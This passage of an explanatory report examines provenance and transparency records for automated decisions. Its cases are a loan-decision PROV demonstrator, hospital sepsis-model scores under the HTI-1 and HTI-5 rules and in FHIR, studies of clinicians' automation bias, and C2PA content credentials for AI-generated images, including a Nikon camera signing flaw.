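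Even this would not help the applicant in loan 1532. The model recommended approval, so a perfect explanation of the model would only tell the applicant why it did so. The officer refused the loan, and the graph doesn't contain the officer's reason. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, point out that software cannot easily observe what an employee was thinking, so someone may have to enter it by hand. Adding a required field for the officer's reason would help this applicant more than any method of explaining models.

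The graph also gives no start or end time for the officer's review, only for the whole process, which took less than two thousandths of a second. The officer here was simulated, but at a real lender the same times would suggest that nobody had read the file, which could bring the decision under the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions. Huynh and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a person's involvement was meaningful. Recording the length of each review would expose officers who decide every case in seconds, but not an officer who spends ten minutes on a file and then simply follows the model.

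### Missing zeros

Applicants can also ask which data the lender excluded. Huynh and colleagues warn that the graph shows only "syntactic usage", meaning that data entered the system, whether or not they affected the result. The demonstrator also appears to list data as excluded when the model probably used them.

The applicant in loan 1532 had no mortgages, and the recorded list of model inputs has no entry for mortgages. In *Provenance for Loan Decision #145*, the graph of an automatic approval, the applicant had four mortgages, and the number 4 appears among the inputs. Two other applicants with no mortgages received explanations saying that the lender had excluded their number of mortgages, while an applicant with one mortgage did not. The most likely cause is that the software saves only nonzero inputs and the query treats a missing input as an excluded one. But a zero can affect a model's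 result as much as any other number, so having no mortgage may have counted for or against these applicants.

If so, the sentence generated from the graph would be false even if every entry in the graph were correct. An engineer who tested the query only on applicants with mortgages would not notice the error.

The inputs for loan 1532 also include a total of 17 credit accounts, a figure that doesn't appear in the application, the credit history or the FICO score. This is probably a shortcut in a demonstration with invented data. At a real lender, an applicant who thought the number was wrong would not know which company to ask for a correction.

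### The Explainability-by-Design method

The 2022 paper turns the approach into a general method called Explainability-by-Design. It came out of a follow-on project called PLEAD. According to Krause, PLEAD had £600,000 of public research funding and partners including the credit bureau Experian and Southampton City Council.

The method has three phases. In the first, lawyers or other experts list the explanations an organisation has to give, with the minimum content and an example sentence for each. A bank, for instance, might have to tell applicants that it used an automated scoring system and name the main data behind the decision. Engineers then carry out four tasks:

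1. They work out which data, activities and people the explanations mention, and design patterns for recording them.
2. They write queries that find these items in the record of a particular decision.
3. They write a plan for each sentence, with its grammar and the gaps for the query's results. A dictionary lets one plan produce "your credit score" for an applicant and "the borrower's credit score" for bank staff.
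4. They set up a separate service, the Explanation Assistant, which receives data from the main system and returns explanations on request.

In the last phase, the people who will use the explanations judge whether they are suitable.

Huynh and colleagues chose fixed sentence plans over generative AI because explanations required by law must not mislead, and generative models sometimes produce false statements. But fixed plans can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, the query collects every credit record that the decision was derived from, and the plan lists them all after "Your credit score was impacted by". Unless the engineers link only the records that changed the score, the graph does not show that every listed record affected it.

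### Two hours per sentence

The researchers tried the engineering phase on simulated versions of two systems, one for credit card applications and one that allocates school places:

| | Credit cards | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Queries | 11 | 4 |
| Sentence plans | 22 | 11 |
| Working days for one person | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

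The credit card figure includes part of the time spent building the Explanation Assistant, which the team then reused for the schools. Huynh and colleagues therefore consider two hours more typical, and they call it an upper bound because they had no graphical tools.

That figure seems optimistic for other organisations. The three engineers had co-written the paper and knew the method well. They estimated their hours afterwards, from the dates of their first and last saved changes and the share of their time each spent on the project. The figure also leaves out the legal analysis, the final validation and the work of connecting the service to a live system. At a bank with decades-old software from several suppliers, that work could easily take more hours than producing all the sentences.

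The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because the record lacked data needed for a sentence in an explanation. They could do this freely because they were simulating the decisions. A lender that found such a gap after launch could fix it for future applicants, but might be unable to recover the missing data about past ones.

The paper reports "overwhelmingly positive" feedback from eight people at a credit agency and four in a school admissions team. All twelve worked for organisations that would give the explanations, so their approval, while encouraging, does not show that rejected applicants or disappointed parents would understand them.

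### Explanations built in conversation

The demonstrator answers only questions its designers anticipated. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chatbot that works out an explanation together with the user, like a teacher responding to a student. The prototype explains a program unrelated to loans, which learns to describe a category (such as Oscar-winning actors) from examples inside and outside it. With each question, a language model receives the conversation so far and a record of the data sources the program used and how it extracted information from them.

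In one conversation, the user asked how the category applies to an actor who has won an Oscar for something other than acting. The chatbot replied that the category covers acting awards, but that its data did not specify how to handle this case. A loan applicant could likewise ask why the officer overruled the model, and an honest chatbot would have to answer that the record doesn't include the reason.

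To test the prototype, Kalo and colleagues had language models play six kinds of user, including an AI engineer and a curious citizen, while another model graded the conversations from 1 to 5. Average scores across the user types ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. No people took part, and Kalo and colleagues say simulated users are not necessarily a substitute for human behaviour.

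The chatbot also mixes the record with the language model's general knowledge. This makes its answers easier to follow, but a reader may not be able to tell which parts come from the record. That is a serious drawback when the answer explains a refused loan. A safer design would link each statement to the entry that supports it, much as the demonstrator prints identifiers in its sentences.

### Passing the record to another organisation

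Singh and colleagues observe that people usually can't see what happens to data once it passes to another program or company. They propose "decision provenance", a record that follows data through the whole chain, up to a decision and on to its later effects. The loan demonstrator covers only the lender's part. FICO's score comes with a date and a range of values, but the graph doesn't record which of FICO's many versions produced it or what data went in. If FICO kept its own PROV record, an auditor could in principle link the two records at the score.

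The companies would have to use the same vocabulary. PROV defines general terms such as "entity" and "used", but the demonstrator's developers had to add their own terms for a loan decision or a credit officer, as PROV-AGENT does for AI agents. If a second lender tagged its officers' reviews as "manual check", a query written for the first lender would not find them, and a careless template might then produce an explanation for applicants that wrongly states no human was involved. Huynh and colleagues accept that their approach fails without the right tags, and call for documentation so that other organisations can adopt them.

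Many lenders would probably adopt the tags if an official European standard specified them. Under the AI Act, as *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The explanations can also have shared types, defined in an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of categories and the relations between them that programs can use. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) presents an ontology with fifteen types of explanation, each with conditions that an explanation must meet to qualify. Credit approval is one of the six uses it covers, and a customer and a loan officer need different types. With a shared ontology, an auditor's software could sort explanations from several lenders and find which types were missing, but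 it could not check whether the explanations were true.

The explanation also needs a link to its record. *PROV-AQ* (Moreau, Hartig and colleagues, 2013) describes how a web server can send the address of a provenance record along with a page. Copying the text alone loses that address, just as it lost the hotel manager's links. The demonstrator's identifiers, such as applications/37, survive copying because they are part of the sentence, but someone outside the lender cannot look them up without access to its records.

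A record can also be valid without being truthful. Two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both are valid PROV, according to the documentation for prov, a Python library for PROV records. The graph of loan 1532 has no digital signature that would reveal later changes. Singh and colleagues recognise that companies may hesitate to keep records that could be used against them, though the records could also clear them of blame. They recommend secure logs and independent verification. Another option is to have the operating system record all data flows automatically, which makes it harder for a developer to omit an awkward step. But the resulting records are enormous and difficult to continue when data move to another machine.

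### Personal data in the record

The graph of loan 1532 shows anyone who opens it the applicant's income, job title, state, partial postcode, years in the job and credit history. The applicant is invented, but a colleague could probably recognise a real person from these details. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that provenance records can be sensitive, and suggest that each organisation keep its own records, control who has access, and allow queries to run across the separate stores. An auditor checking whether officers really review their cases could then receive the times and staff numbers without seeing anyone's income.

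They leave open how long organisations should keep the records. A lender that deletes them after a year cannot answer an applicant who complains in the second year, but the longer it keeps them, the more people a theft would expose. The records can also help protect privacy, because a lender that has tracked where it sent someone's data can find the copies when that person asks it to erase them.

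## Risk predictions in hospital record systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs can fail within hours. Many hospitals therefore run software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the readings and test results in the electronic record. The people who use these scores have much less time than a loan officer does, and they may transfer the patient to another hospital with the score in her file.

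In an invented example, a county hospital buys a sepsis model from a specialist company. The hospital's record system, from another company, sends the model a patient's latest readings every 15 minutes and receives a score between 0 and 1. The hospital set the threshold for alerting staff at 0.6. At 6:10 one morning a patient scores 0.72, a nurse sees the alert, and a doctor orders blood tests and antibiotics. That afternoon an ambulance takes the patient to a larger hospital, which imports her record.

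To judge the 0.72, anyone at either hospital would need to know what the model predicts, over what period, and how often it has been right about patients like this one.

### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

A model's results at one hospital can be a poor guide to its results at another. The best-known example is a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals had adopted from Epic, a large US supplier of record systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

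The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the figure was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

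Only 12% of the alerts concerned patients who had sepsis. That share depends on the hospital as well as the model. If $s$ is the proportion of sepsis cases that the model flags, $c$ is the proportion of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and $p$ is the proportion of patients who have sepsis, then the share of correct alerts is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}$$

In Michigan the sensitivity $s$ was 0.33, the specificity $c$ was 0.83 and the prevalence of sepsis $p$ was about 0.066. With the same $s$ and $c$, about a quarter of alerts would be correct at a hospital where 15% of patients have sepsis, but only about 4% at one where 2% do. But $s$ and $c$ also vary between hospitals, because they order different tests and admit different patients.

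Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is fair, but it implies that the supplier's figures do not apply until someone has checked them locally. In 2022 Epic overhauled the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data, so the Michigan results apply to an old version.

The timing of a score matters too. In 2024 Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, published *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The Epic model's figure was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those from before the first blood culture order. The model's scores apparently reflected doctors' suspicions, through the tests and treatments they ordered.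 A doctor at the second hospital who reads 0.72 as independent evidence of sepsis could be counting a colleague's suspicion twice, unless she can see which inputs the model had at 6:10.

### The 31 source attributes of HTI-1

US regulators tried to get some of this information to hospitals by certifying record systems. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Developers join voluntarily, but hospitals rely on certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes. New certification requirements for predictive tools, added by a rule known as HTI-1, took effect in January 2025.

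The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 "source attributes" for a predictive tool, which together resemble a model card. The developer had to describe each one in plain language and keep the description up to date, but for 11 of them it could state that the information was not available:

| Subject | Attributes | Developer could state "not available" |
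|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Purpose, patients and users | 4 | 0 |
| Unsuitable uses and known risks | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and input variables | 4 | 0 |
| Steps to ensure fairness | 2 | 0 |
| Testing on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring, including local results | 4 | 2 |
| Updates and rechecking | 2 | 2 |

The optional answers include nearly everything the Michigan study would have contributed. A developer had to report how well its model did on test data from the same source as the training data, but could leave blank the results from other hospitals and from the hospital reading the card. A developer often cannot know how its model performs at a customer's site, but an honest "not available" would at least have prompted the hospital to check.

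The attributes also don't include a version number. The same regulation requires the release date and any revision date for older decision aids based on published guidelines, but for predictive tools it requires only a description of how often the developer updates them. A safety officer who opened the card in June would find an up-to-date description of the June model, but couldn't be sure whether it also applied to a score from March.

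The duties to write the descriptions and to analyse and reduce risks, such as unfairness or poor reliability, covered only tools that the record-system developer supplied as part of its own product. Our county hospital bought its sepsis model elsewhere, so the record system only had to provide fields where selected staff could enter and edit the attributes. The hospital would have to get that information from the sepsis company, and HTI-1 gave it no power to demand it. The same screen could therefore show a complete card for the developer's readmission score and an empty one for the sepsis model.

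### The removal of the requirements in HTI-5

On December 29, 2025, less than a year after these requirements took effect, ONC published a proposal in the Federal Register to drop them. The proposal, called HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. According to *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

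ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. It scaled back its cuts to 14 criteria but still removed the AI requirements. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes the source attributes for predictive tools, the risk management requirement, and the duty to keep both under review. As of early December 2026, the old requirements are still formally in force, but they end on December 28.

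Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, gives ONC's main reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. A large majority of commenters on the AI part opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards were meant for the teams that buy software and check its safety, who read them before a tool goes live.

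The commenters have the stronger argument on this point. HTI-1 required access for "a limited set of identified users", which suggests that the rule was not meant to serve every nurse. ONC's complaint about clinical utility is harder to dismiss, since a card that a committee files away does not help patients, but a year was very little time to demonstrate a benefit. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it does not settle the question.

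Opponents also doubt that other regulators will fill the gap. Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability* describes the requirements as narrow, but among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision aids inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. That leaves the discrimination rule, which would not help a hospital whose sepsis model performs equally poorly for all groups of patients.

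The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-system developers, broadly welcomed the final rule but was still evaluating the details. Its members can still publish the cards, and large hospitals can insist that they do. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write all 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A hospital that follows this advice should also ask for the version number, which the federal list lacked. Small hospitals will probably find it harder to get such terms.

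The change affects the county hospital's sepsis model less than the argument suggests. HTI-1 never required the company that supplies the model to write anything. The hospital will lose only its guaranteed set of fields, and it can keep the same information in a spreadsheet.

### A FHIR record for a score of 0.72

A source attribute describes the sepsis model in general, so even a perfect card would not have travelled with the patient. Information about her particular score has to go into her medical record. Hospitals increasingly exchange records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7. ONC wants them to use it more, and *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of ONC's HTI-5, presents the deregulation partly as a way to prepare for future requirements based on FHIR.

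FHIR divides a medical record into small, linkable units called resources. Three types of resource can describe the sepsis score. An Observation holds a measurement or finding, a Device identifies the equipment or software that produced it, and a Provenance resource, modelled on W3C PROV, records who or what produced another resource and from which inputs. FHIR's security label AIAST ("artificial intelligence asserted") marks data as coming from AI. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to combine these parts so that a reader can see that AI was involved and look up which model was used.

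The county hospital's record of the 6:10 score could look like this, in simplified form:

| Resource | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Code | Risk of sepsis within six hours |
| | Value | 0.72 |
| | Time | March 4, 2026, 06:10 |
| | Security label | AIAST |
| | Derived from | Heart rate 118, temperature 38.9°C, white cell count 15.2 |
| | Device | Link to the sepsis model |
| Device | Manufacturer | The sepsis company |
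| | Version | 3.2.1 |
| Provenance | Target | Link to the Observation |
| | Agent | The sepsis model, on behalf of the county hospital |
| | Entity | Links to the three readings |

If a doctor later confirms the assessment, the hospital can add her to the Provenance resource as a verifier. The record then shows that the model produced the assessment and a doctor checked it.

Some useful facts have no obvious place in these fields. The county hospital's alert level of 0.6 is a setting in its own software, and its local test results are probably in a committee's files. An explanation, such as a list of the readings that raised the score most, would need its own field. As in the loan demonstrator, the record shows which readings the model received but not whether they affected the score. The sepsis company could also retrain the model without changing the version number, "3.2.1".

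Programmers can also record the number incorrectly in FHIR. Its separate resource for predictions, RiskAssessment, stores a decimal probability as a percentage, up to 100. If a programmer moves a sepsis score of 0.72 there without converting it, a 72% risk becomes a 0.72% risk.

### What the second hospital receives

If the larger hospital's software requests the patient's Observations, the AIAST label arrives with the score because it is inside the Observation. The link to the Device arrives too, but it points to a resource on the county hospital's server, which the larger hospital may not have permission to open. The Provenance resource arrives only if the software asks for it, because the link runs from the Provenance to the Observation, and nothing in the Observation shows that a Provenance resource exists.

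Many systems would keep even less. An import program often copies a value into a local table with columns for the name of the test, the result and the date, and the doctor would then see this:

| Test | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis risk | 0.72 | March 4, 2026 |

The number appears in a list of laboratory results and looks like one of them, so she cannot tell that a model produced it, let alone which version. She also does not know whether it covers six hours or the whole stay, or that the county hospital's staff treated anything above 0.6 as urgent.

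The larger hospital may also run its own sepsis model. If that model scores the patient at 0.45 the next morning, the record system could draw a line from 0.72 down to 0.45, and a tired doctor would think the patient was getting better. But the two models may use different inputs and scales, and 0.45 could be the more alarming result, so it would be safer to show no chart at all.

The sending hospital can prevent much of the loss by sending the Observation, Device and Provenance in one bundle, preferably digitally signed. It can also put a copy of the Device information inside the Observation, so that any request for the score also returns it. Neither method helps if the receiving software discards every field it has no column for. The larger hospital should refuse to chart any score that arrives without a model and version.

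### The AI Model Passport

A version number in a Device resource is only a label that somebody typed. In *AI Model Passport*, Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025) propose giving each medical model a digital identity that others can verify, with a record of how its developers built it. They object that people usually write model cards by hand after building the model, in prose that software cannot compare. Their open-source tool, AIPassport, collects much of the information automatically during development.

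The passport follows the model through five stages:

1. Hospitals collect patient data, remove the names and convert everything to common formats.
2. Specialists clean and annotate the data. A radiologist might outline a tumour on each scan, and the passport records who did so, because an inexperienced annotator can make the finished model worse.
3. Developers prepare the data for training, and the tool logs each step with its settings.
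4. They train several candidate models and choose one.
5. Hospitals use the chosen model while monitoring software watches for a fall in performance.

The tool combines formal vocabularies, including PROV, with existing programs such as Git, which tracks versions of code, and a similar program for data and models. Kalokyri and colleagues demonstrated it on a model that outlines lesions in prostate scans, using data from more than 14,300 patients in ProCAncer-I, an EU-funded project. Several institutions in the project have used the tool to develop other models.

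At the fourth stage, the passport keeps information only about the selected model, since records of every training run would take up too much space. If a developer tries 200 models and picks the best, the test result will tend to be inflated, partly by luck, and an auditor will not see the other 199 models in the passport.

The Michigan researchers could have learned a good deal from a passport about how Epic built its model, but they would still have had to measure how it performed on their own patients. Because a passport is a record about a model, the sepsis score would have to include the passport's identifier to be linked to it, most naturally in the Device resource. A company that makes a sepsis model and treats its training data as a trade secret may refuse to issue a passport, and no US rule now requires even the shorter description in HTI-1.

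### Explanations and diagnostic accuracy

Records of this kind mostly serve committees and investigators. A doctor at the bedside is more likely to see an explanation next to the score, and might hope it will help her catch the model's mistakes. Experiments so far give little evidence that it does.

The main study is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases, with chest X-rays, about patients who had trouble breathing, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases, the participants also saw a model's prediction. Half of these predictions came from a standard model and half from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased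 model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw explanations, which were heat maps showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

Without any AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
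| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased models harmed diagnosis far more than the standard model helped it. The heat maps often highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have alerted participants to the problem, but adding them recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The cases came from real patients, but participants worked through them online and their answers didn't affect anyone's treatment, so they may have taken less care than they would on a ward. They also had no other patients waiting, which could have had the opposite effect.

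A clearer explanation can make doctors follow a model more closely without making them more accurate. In 2025 Hur, Lee and colleagues published *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, an experiment that measured how far 63 doctors moved towards a model's advice. A doctor who first estimated 40, was advised 60 and settled on 50 would score 0.5. The average was 0.50 for doctors who saw only the model's result, 0.61 with a chart of Shapley values, and 0.73 when a written clinical explanation accompanied the chart. Following the advice more closely helps when the model is right, but when it is wrong, the chart with a written explanation would presumably do the most harm.

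Training may not protect doctors from AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan a language model's advice on six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, while the others scored 84.9%. The trial was small, but its result is consistent with that of the JAMA experiment.

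The evidence favours catching a faulty model before clinicians use it. A committee that compared the biased pneumonia model's accuracy for patients over and under 80 would quickly find the fault, but most of the hundreds of clinicians who looked at one case at a time missed it. HTI-1's fairness attributes called for this kind of comparison.

People do sometimes overrule a model in many cases, as records from 2026 show. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. They had time to read each file, and reviewing these requests was their job, so a nurse with a sepsis alert and six other patients may do much worse.

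The public knows these figures only because someone stored the AI's result separately from the final decision and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued to obtain the records. Hospitals could learn as much about their own alerts. HTI-1 required record systems to let users give feedback and to export that feedback with the action taken, the user and the date, but only for older guideline-based aids. For a sepsis model, the county hospital would have to keep its own log of which alerts staff dismissed and which of those patients turned out to have sepsis.

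## Signed origin records attached to images

People who see an image on social media usually don't know who made it and can't ask them about it, so any record of its origin has to come with the file. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI. C2PA calls each record a manifest, and uses the name Content Credentials with the public.

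In a hypothetical example, a designer at a flood-relief charity asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded high street. She uses a photo editor's AI tool to remove a van, then posts the picture on a social platform. A man whose own town has just flooded sees it and wants to know whether it is a photograph.

### The generator's manifest

The generator attaches a manifest to the picture in four steps:

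1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. One gives the time of creation, the name of the tool, and a code meaning that a trained model made the whole image. Another contains a hash of the picture.
2. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a single document called the claim.
3. It signs the claim with the private key of the company that runs the generator.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into the image file, or into a separate file if the format has no room for them.

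If a forger repaints part of the street in the image and changes the hash and the claim to match, the signature check fails. But he could sign the altered claim with his own key and call himself a news agency. To prevent this, every signer needs a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and a validator (a program that checks manifests) looks for the signer's authority on that list. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from C2PA co-founder Microsoft, stresses that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer.

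The hash can't cover the whole file, because the manifest is inside the file and contains the hash. Signing software therefore leaves some bytes out of the hash, and C2PA lets it leave out others for privacy. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) describe a Google Pixel 10 Pro photo whose hash didn't cover the GPS location. They changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one without warning. Google has since adopted some of their suggestions for the phone.

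### The editor's manifest

When the designer opens the picture in her editor, the editor begins a second manifest. The first entry is an "opened" action that lists the generated picture as an ingredient and links to the generator's manifest. The next entry records the AI edit and can include the coordinates of the changed area. In an example from C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels marks where an AI tool removed a tree. The editor then computes a new hash and signs the manifest with its own company's key. The file now contains both manifests.

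A validator can check only the newer manifest against the picture, because the generator's hash matches an earlier version that had a van in it. For the earlier history, the viewer has to trust that the editing software recorded its ingredients correctly. If the designer had pasted in a generated sky that had no manifest, the software could still have declared the sky to be AI-generated, but only the software's own signature would support that claim.

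### Model names, versions and prompts

C2PA's guidance requires a generator to identify its tool, and the examples include a version, such as "3.5", which may be the version of the product rather than of the model behind it. Another record, the AI disclosure, can describe the model itself. In Google's *ai disclosure assertion.proto* (2026), a code file for handling this record, only the model type is required. The name and identifier are optional, and the version has no field of its own.

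An older and simpler system does have one. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, defines the caption and credit fields that photographers have embedded in their files since the 1990s. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining IPTC metadata*, a 2025 update added fields for the AI system, its version, the prompt and the prompt's writer. The two systems compare as follows:

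| | C2PA manifest | IPTC fields |
|---|---|---|
| Code for "made by a trained model" | Yes | Yes, the same code |
| Generating tool | Required for a new AI image | Optional |
| Version | Beside the tool's name | Separate optional field |
| Prompt | Optional | Optional |
| Why the image looks as it does | No field | No field |
| Signature | Yes | No |

Anyone can add or delete the IPTC code for AI with one command in a free program, and the file keeps no trace of the change. Software can also lose the code by accident. Some programs keep the oldest IPTC fields and discard the newer ones, so a picture may arrive with the photographer's name but without the AI code.

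The prompt is the closest thing to an explanation that a C2PA manifest can hold. The manifest can also include any reference images, the settings, and the seed (the number that starts the random part of the process). With all of these and the same model, an engineer might be able to reproduce the picture. But suppose the flooded street has a church very like the one in the viewer's town. The prompt would show that the designer hadn't asked for a church, and nothing in the manifest would show why the model drew one. C2PA also allows a reference to the training data, but that wouldn't show which of perhaps billions of images influenced the church.

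Many manifests will not include the prompt. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal information and advises companies to get the writer's consent. An artist interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) considered prompts proprietary creative work.

### Uploads to social platforms

Once the designer uploads her picture, the platform will probably delete both manifests. For the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that users had to click to open.

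A platform can read a manifest, delete it and still show its own label, so several audits have counted labels as well as surviving records. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), a smaller audit published in September, reports that platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads.

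| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

Instagram seems to have improved a lot, but the audits used different files, and the result depends heavily on which generator made a file. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains the March results by which records each generator wrote and each platform could read. Meta's generator wrote only IPTC fields, which LinkedIn did not read. Google and OpenAI wrote C2PA manifests, which Instagram apparently did not read. Pinterest checked for both, but could read OpenAI's manifests and not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard. IPTC recommends that generators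 write both kinds of record, which would be an easy improvement.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts and found that most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. That label can stay with the image when it is posted to another site, but it records TikTok's judgement and doesn't identify the generator or editor.

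AI labels can also appear on ordinary photographs, because phones routinely merge several exposures and sharpen the result with AI. Vít's Czech article *Když fotíte realitu a sociální síť vidí AI* describes how a photo from a Pixel phone can appear on X with a notice that AI helped to make it, though the owner only pressed the shutter. The detailed record might have explained the notice, but X reduces it to a few words.

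*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA manifest as evidence when present but says its absence shows nothing, since creators can choose not to add one and screenshots remove it. The man in the flood example would be wrong to conclude from a missing label that the street is real. According to LeeYouk, the September audit found platform labels on only 33% of a sample of deepfakes that experts had identified.

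### Recovering a deleted manifest

C2PA has a way to reconnect a picture with its manifest. The generator puts an invisible watermark containing an identifier into the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in a database. If a platform deletes the manifest, a validator can read the identifier from the watermark and fetch the copy.

A fingerprint can also link a picture to its manifest, without a watermark. Unlike an ordinary hash, it depends on the picture's general appearance, so a compressed copy produces a similar fingerprint and a validator can search the database for the nearest match. The creator does not have to alter the picture, so there is no mark for a forger to remove. But two different pictures that look alike may also have similar fingerprints, and the validator could return the wrong manifest. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful to investigators who examine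 a case by hand, but too unreliable for results shown to the public. They favour signed manifests combined with watermarks.

When a platform compresses an image, the copy no longer matches the hash in the manifest, even if the manifest is the right one. The validator can still show where the picture came from, but it can't use the hash to rule out later changes. If the manifest includes a small preview image, the viewer can compare it with the copy by eye. He would notice a missing church but might not notice a different shop sign.

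These methods work only if someone has added the watermark, kept the database running and given the public a tool. In late 2025, OpenAI and Google both kept their watermark detectors closed to the public, according to the Post. One reason to keep a detector closed is that attackers can use an open one to practise removing the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies open their detectors.

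### A signed picture of a pug flying a plane

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025 and confirmed a fault eight days after the release, on September 4. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Adam Horshack, a Z6 III user, exploited the fault. He generated a picture of a pug piloting a plane and converted it to Nikon's own file format with the help of a second camera. Then he used the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several pictures, to make the Z6 III sign an exact digital copy of the picture.

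The certificate was genuine and the hash matched the picture. The signature correctly showed that a Nikon camera had signed the file, but the claim that the camera had captured the scene was false. Young and colleagues want cameras to protect their signing with secure hardware, which would make a key harder to steal. But Horshack didn't need to steal a key, because the camera signed what he gave it.

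Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect pictures already signed. It then told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Because revocation applies to certificates rather than individual pictures, it casts as much doubt on honest photos as on the fake pug picture.

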